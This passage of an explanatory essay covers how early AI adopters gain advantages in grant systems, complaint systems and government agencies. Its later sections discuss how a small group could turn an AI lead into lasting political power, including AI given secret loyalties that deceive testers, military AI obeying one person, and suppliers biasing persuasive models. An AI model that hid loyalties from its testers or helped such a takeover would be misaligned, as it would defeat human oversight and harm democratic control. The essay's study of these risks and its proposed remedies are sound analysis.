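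Other institutions have restricted what people submit or asked for more proof that they understand it. SocArXiv, a similar website for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 while it wrote a policy, as its director, Cohen (2026), explains. The 2027 rules for STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, require authors to explain their work. This could restore part of the lost signal, because explaining a paper well without understanding it is harder than having AI write one.

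### Do caps favour newcomers or established names?

A cap on grant applications seems fairest to newcomers when established researchers submit the most. Someone who submits one application a year loses nothing under NIH's cap and faces slightly fewer competing applications. NIH expects the cap to affect relatively few researchers.

The details of these limits can favour established groups, however. arXiv's limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit. A group of ten could post 20 papers a month, while a lone researcher could post two. The NIH cap is harder to avoid this way because it applies to everyone who leads a project, including joint leaders.

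Submission caps are hardest on individuals who have learned to do the work of a whole team with AI, whether or not they are new to the field. Avasthi (2026) criticises arXiv's limit, pointing out that rejected papers count towards it and that nobody may have more than three submissions in progress. She argues that moderators' time now limits how much science enters the record, even though researchers with AI can get from a question to a result in days. In her view, the cap holds back real gains in productivity as well as keeping out junk.

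A cap also doesn't make the remaining submissions easier to judge. If reviewers respond as employers on the freelance site did, they will rely more on applicants' past work, which favours established applicants. Newcomers could then do worse despite facing fewer rival applications. A funder could test this by comparing success rates for first-time and experienced applicants before and after a cap, preferably alongside a similar programme without one.

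### When the other side helps to change the rules

The increase was much larger in the complaint system, where the CFPB reports that complaints about credit reports rose from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. It attributes the rise to several overlapping causes, including firms that promise to repair people's credit records, social media influencers and AI tools. Nobody has measured how much of the rise is due to AI.

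Relief grew as complaints rose, so people were not simply competing for a fixed amount. The three national credit reporting companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Some of this relief may have been undeserved, since the regulator says that certain businesses try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

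In February 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began warning people not to complain about a credit report until they had disputed the error with the credit reporting company. It also required complainants to agree to new statements about their eligibility, which NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, calls onerous and legally dubious. A wider overhaul followed on 24 June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and anyone who helps with a complaint must say so.

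The three credit reporting companies and their trade groups influenced the February changes, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. They had objected to "meritless" and robot-generated complaints. Like insurers in court, these companies are repeat players and have more at stake in the procedure than a consumer who wants one error corrected.

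Experts disagree about whom the new steps will stop. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, expects them to deter legitimate complaints but do little about frivolous ones, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. That is plausible for identity checks, because a credit repair business can learn the procedure once and repeat it for every client. Joann Needleman, another expert, calls the number of duplicate complaints overwhelming. Requiring people to dispute the error first could reduce that number.

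Early AI users may have gained a lasting advantage here, even though anyone can now use the same chatbots. Someone who got an error corrected in 2023 probably still has a better credit record. Someone who starts using AI in 2026 has a better chatbot but must complete a longer procedure, which also applies to people who don't use AI. Early users can bring about restrictions that mostly affect the people who come after them.

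### Agencies against applicants, and against each other

Institutions might need fewer restrictions if they could use AI as easily as the people who write to them. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. Vaintrob's main concern is that a growing gap would leave the government unable to respond to dangers from advanced AI and would weaken trust in democratic institutions. Slow adoption also causes trouble in ordinary work, such as reading applications, because agencies, like large companies, take longer than a single applicant to change how they work.

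Agencies have begun to respond. NIH uses software to detect AI-written applications, and the complaints regulator is building tools to check addresses and share information with companies automatically. Detection and address checks mainly help an agency reject submissions. Using AI to find the strongest applications or the most serious complaints would help more with the agency's original task, but applicants would then have a reason to tailor their applications to the agency's AI.

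Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal adoption has sped up in recent years but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. It draws on agencies' official inventories of their AI uses, federal job data and interviews with government technologists.

There is very little evidence on whether AI helps one agency gain at another's expense. The inventories show which agencies use AI, but not whether using it won them a larger budget or more responsibilities. Large agencies usually had more money and technical staff to begin with, so even a strong correlation between AI use and budget growth would be weak evidence that AI caused the growth.

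An agency with better AI might answer legislators' questions faster, make a stronger case for its budget or take over work that a slower agency does badly. Such gains could last, because legislators often start from last year's budget when they set the next one. But if AI lets 80 people do the work of 100, legislators may cut the budget for the other 20 posts and give the money to an agency that needs more staff.

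A useful study would track the budgets, staff and legal duties of similar offices that received the same AI system in different years. It would cover several budget rounds, including some after the later offices had learned to use the system. The researchers would also need to check whether the early offices were chosen to receive it first because they were already in political favour.

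## Could an early lead in AI turn into lasting political power?

An early AI user who wins a grant or a lawsuit usually can't stop rivals from obtaining the same tools. A government can block rivals' access, and a company with enough influence over a government might be able to as well. Some researchers therefore fear that a small group could use a temporary lead in AI to take political power, then keep that power after the lead would otherwise have faded.

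The argument that an early lead could become lasting power has three steps. First, a small group gets much better AI than anyone else, or far more of it. The group then uses the AI to win office, build wealth or gain control of armed forces. Finally, it changes the rules, or replaces the people who enforce them, so that rivals can't catch up. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which most people lose their say and can't meaningfully contest or reverse the result. A party that used better software to win two elections wouldn't meet this definition, but it might if it then cancelled the third.

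### Why AI might remove an old check on power

Powerful people have always needed others to carry out their plans. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak plans and workers can strike. If AI did their work, a leader would no longer have to persuade them. That could make coups possible even in mature democracies, where they almost never happen today.

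Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed case that AI could enable coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). They describe three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that testers fail to find. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Those who might exploit these dangers include heads of state, military officers and AI company executives.

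Power could also shift more slowly, according to 80,000 Hours. Governments have a practical reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. If a few AI companies provided most of the revenue, officials would have more reason to please those companies. People may also come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour whoever built them, which would make it harder to notice the shift and organise against it.

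In a fictional scenario on the same page, an AI company uses its early lead to win three of nine seats on a government council that oversees AI. Six years later, the company's executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to because its systems draft most of the council's proposals and select the information the other members see.

The answer depends on how much human work AI can replace, and how soon. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. Such different answers to similar questions suggest that the survey is a poor guide to timing.

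### Which routes need a long lead?

A group needs exclusive access to the best AI for some of these routes, but only a short lead, or none, for others. The table shows how much of a lead each route described by 80,000 Hours requires, with an ordinary election added for comparison.

| Route to power | What the group needs | How long its lead must last |
|---|---|---|
| Winning an election | A somewhat better campaign | Until election day |
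| Growing richer than the rest of the world | A near-monopoly on much better AI | Years |
| Giving orders to military AI | Authority over systems the armed forces already use | No lead needed |
| Hiding loyalties in other people's AI | The skill to deceive testers | Until the AI is in use, or longer if later tests could expose it |
| Hacking military systems | Much stronger attack than defence | Until defenders repair the flaws |
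| Outwitting everyone else | Exclusive access to vastly better AI | Long enough to carry out the plan |

Once a group holds office, it needs legal authority or force to change the rules, and AI may not matter. Winners rewrote election laws long before computers existed. An AI lead of a few months could therefore have lasting effects if it decided one close election and the winners then used their majority to change how later elections work. This route is the most like the contests between Rivera and Cole, but it is limited by how little AI has been shown to change votes.

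Command of military AI is the clearest case in which AI could bring political power without a technology lead. If a country's armed forces relied on AI that obeyed only the president, the president would gain power from commanding those systems, even if every other country used the same model.

### How big a lead would be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the most extreme version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a project as having a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world completely, even if it chooses not to. To judge how large a lead one project might have, he looked at the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six strategic technologies.

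| Technology | First country, year | Lag of the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

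The average lag is about 26 months and the median is 20. Spies and published research helped the follower in many of these cases, as did just knowing that something was possible.

Whether a lag of this size is decisive depends on how fast AI improves. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to bring its AI from human level to the point where the AI makes most of its own improvements, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. A rival six months behind would still be three months from the self-improvement stage when the leader finished. A rival two months behind would have entered that stage a month before the leader finished, and perhaps neither project could dominate the other.

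The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its bombs to take over the world. Participants in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, disagreed about whether it could have done so. Grace observed that even if the country could have dominated the world, any small group within it would have struggled to do the same. Using the bomb required pilots, engineers and an elected president. A small group can take over its country's lead only if it doesn't need the cooperation of such people.

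### Could gradual progress be enough?

Bostrom's example depends on a sudden burst of progress at one project. Many people expect AI to improve more gradually and in many places at once, which should leave nobody far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could still get far enough ahead. He thought that at several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI made everything happen 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been.

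Kokotajlo argued that a project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's, without having to discover more than the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

He later decided that his main argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead when its rivals make 10 discoveries a year, so it has made 30 discoveries that they haven't. If everyone's pace rises tenfold, the rivals need less than four months to make those 30. To be three years ahead at the new pace, the project would need 300 discoveries that its rivals lack. The more it relies on public research, which helps its rivals equally, the harder it is to get that many.

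After his correction, Kokotajlo still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years. He pictured the company taking over a government through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology, rather than by force. His correction weakens the case for a runaway lead in a field where many developers share ideas, but much less so if one developer does most of the research itself and keeps it secret.

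Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose views Kokotajlo was answering, had argued in the 2014 discussion that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest share of world output even if it became 10,000 times more productive. Christiano thought a company that grew so rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in AI capabilities, because governments might then react too late.

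### Why power might stay spread out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that such a jump in capability would quickly give anyone power. They distinguish inventing better models from the slower work of building products, changing how organisations run and persuading people to trust the results. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. A laboratory with a highly capable model would still need hospitals, banks and armies to adopt it, and each would do so at its own speed.

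The evidence from companies mostly supports them. Few of the firms surveyed had seen any effect on productivity, and early adopters in manufacturing lost output at first. Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests has held up less well. AI has since beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, but those conversations were about policy opinions and small gifts to charity, which is an easier test than the one in their prediction.

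The argument also applies to some routes in the table more than others. Growing richer than everyone else requires millions of people to use a product, whereas hacking does not, and an army can adopt AI on its commander's orders.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a similar conclusion from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, even if others invent it or lead the most prominent industry. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it trained many more engineers to use machine tools in ordinary factories. If AI follows this pattern, a country that restricts it to a few trusted organisations could fall behind one that lets everybody use it. But Ding's cases span decades and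 concern rivalry between countries, so they don't show what a small group could do within a single country.

Repeated elections are another check, because a party with a modest advantage has to keep winning. A party with a 60% chance of winning each election would win four in a row only 13% of the time, if the results were independent. The Republicans controlled Congress and used AI more in 2026, but lost both chambers. This check works only while elections remain fair, which is why the third step of the argument matters so much.

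Antitrust law can stop a dominant company from excluding competitors, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. A lead of several months would have ended, or become another kind of advantage, long before such a case was decided. Antitrust law is also designed to protect competition in markets, so a company could gain great political influence without breaking it.

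Competing suppliers act faster, because open models trail the best closed ones by only months. Competition is much weaker in the hardware that all these models need. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Rival models offer less protection if they all run in those three companies' data centres.

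### When the supplier has the power

Even if every campaign had the same persuasive AI model, the companies that build and control such models could gain power. They could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in discussing their comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers.

A small bias in an AI system could matter because it would affect many contests at once. Suppose Rivera and Cole start level and rent the same system, but it raises his campaign's output by 50% and hers by 40%. Under the share-of-effort rule, her chance of winning falls from 50% to 48.3%. The effect on one race is small, but across 100 equally close races her party would expect to win nearly two fewer seats. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting this bias from election results alone would take about 6,600 races.

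Testing the model directly would be much easier. A researcher could open two accounts, ask for the same work on behalf of each party and compare the results. Such tests need a clear definition of equal treatment, because models have argued some positions more persuasively than others, and no one has shown that their developers intended this.

Voters are unlikely to notice false claims on their own. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their conversation partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The accuracy of persuasive AI therefore depends heavily on the people who build and deploy it.

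Suppliers can also favor a party openly by serving it and refusing another. Refusing all campaigns treats the parties alike, but it helps whichever side needs AI least. In either case, customers can switch if a comparable supplier will take them.

Cheap persuasive AI might instead spread power. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents. That benefit also depends on AI suppliers, who decide what these groups may use and how much they pay.

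### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a dispute between the US Department of War and its supplier Anthropic, each side has tried to set the terms on which the government uses Claude. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

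On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The government mainly argued that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, 2026). The majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

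On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that the Secretary did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel label, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

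The Pentagon and Anthropic each have a serious argument about who should hold power. In the Pentagon's favor, voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and an army that depends on a supplier's consent may lose it in the middle of a war. In Anthropic's favor, a company is normally free to decide what it will sell, and the Pentagon could have bought AI elsewhere without calling Anthropic a risk. The two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude also worry people who fear AI-enabled coups.

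The outcome may outlast any company's lead in AI, because the precedent will apply to future suppliers too. If the ruling stands, other AI companies will have more reason to accept whatever terms the government wants. If Anthropic wins, suppliers will be better able to refuse those terms, which would give them a check on the government that no voter has approved. The ruling was still in force in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

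Competition between suppliers protects the government from depending on Anthropic, but it also means that one company's refusal can't prevent a use that another company will allow. If society wants firm limits on military AI or surveillance, a law that binds every supplier and agency would be more reliable than a clause in one contract.

### Which remedies break which step?

Wider access addresses the first step by making it harder for one group to have much better AI than everyone else. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely whenever this is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. Access is only useful if it includes enough computing power, since a legislature running one AI agent could not easily check an executive branch running a million.

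Wide access increases the risk of misuse. A model that lets Cole match Rivera's campaign may also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or a terrorist develop a biological weapon. The danger is greatest with open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Renting a model through a service with safeguards reduces this danger but leaves the supplier in control. Releasing a model early to selected defenders gives them time to fix flaws, but it creates a privileged group and gives power to whoever chooses its members.

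Some people would accept more concentration for the sake of safety, because a developer with no competitors would be under less pressure to cut corners and fewer people could misuse the technology. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become the only developer might make everyone more reckless. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI to a few organisations creates the concentration of power that others fear. The balance probably differs by capability, since there is a strong case for restricting detailed help with biological weapons but hardly any for restricting the ability to write leaflets.

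If laboratories disclosed what their internal models can do, outsiders could see whether one of them had a dangerous lead. Early warning is valuable because, in the RAND simulations of rival economies, followers did much better against self-reinforcing technology if they acted early. Useful reports would cover test results, how much of the company's research its AI does, and who may use the unreleased model and for what purposes. Publishing all of this could help competitors or speed up a race, so companies might share some of it confidentially with several public bodies. Whistleblower protections would help if a company left something out.

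Limits on exclusive use by a government or party apply to the second step, where a group uses better AI to gain office or control of armed force. Legislators could require a company that sells a model to one campaign to offer it to rivals on the same terms, and researchers could use the paired accounts described above to check compliance. For military AI, 80,000 Hours suggests training systems to follow the law and auditing them for secret loyalties. It also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could prevent a takeover by executives but make one by officials easier. Splitting oversight among the legislature, courts and independent auditors would reduce the risk of a takeover by officials.

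An AI system that obeys the law offers little protection against a group that can rewrite the law. Guarding against the third step therefore requires stronger checks on rule changes. A constitution could delay any change to election law until after the next election, or require that such changes have support from more than one party. A delay would give rivals time to close much of the gap before the new rules took effect.

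These checks don't require anyone to know who has the best AI, or to slow down research. But they would also delay good reforms, including new laws on AI, and they can protect unfair rules that an earlier majority passed. They also depend on people to enforce them. A court order has little effect if the police and soldiers who would carry it out have been replaced by AI systems that obey one person. The most important rule change to guard against may therefore be a change to whom those systems must obey.
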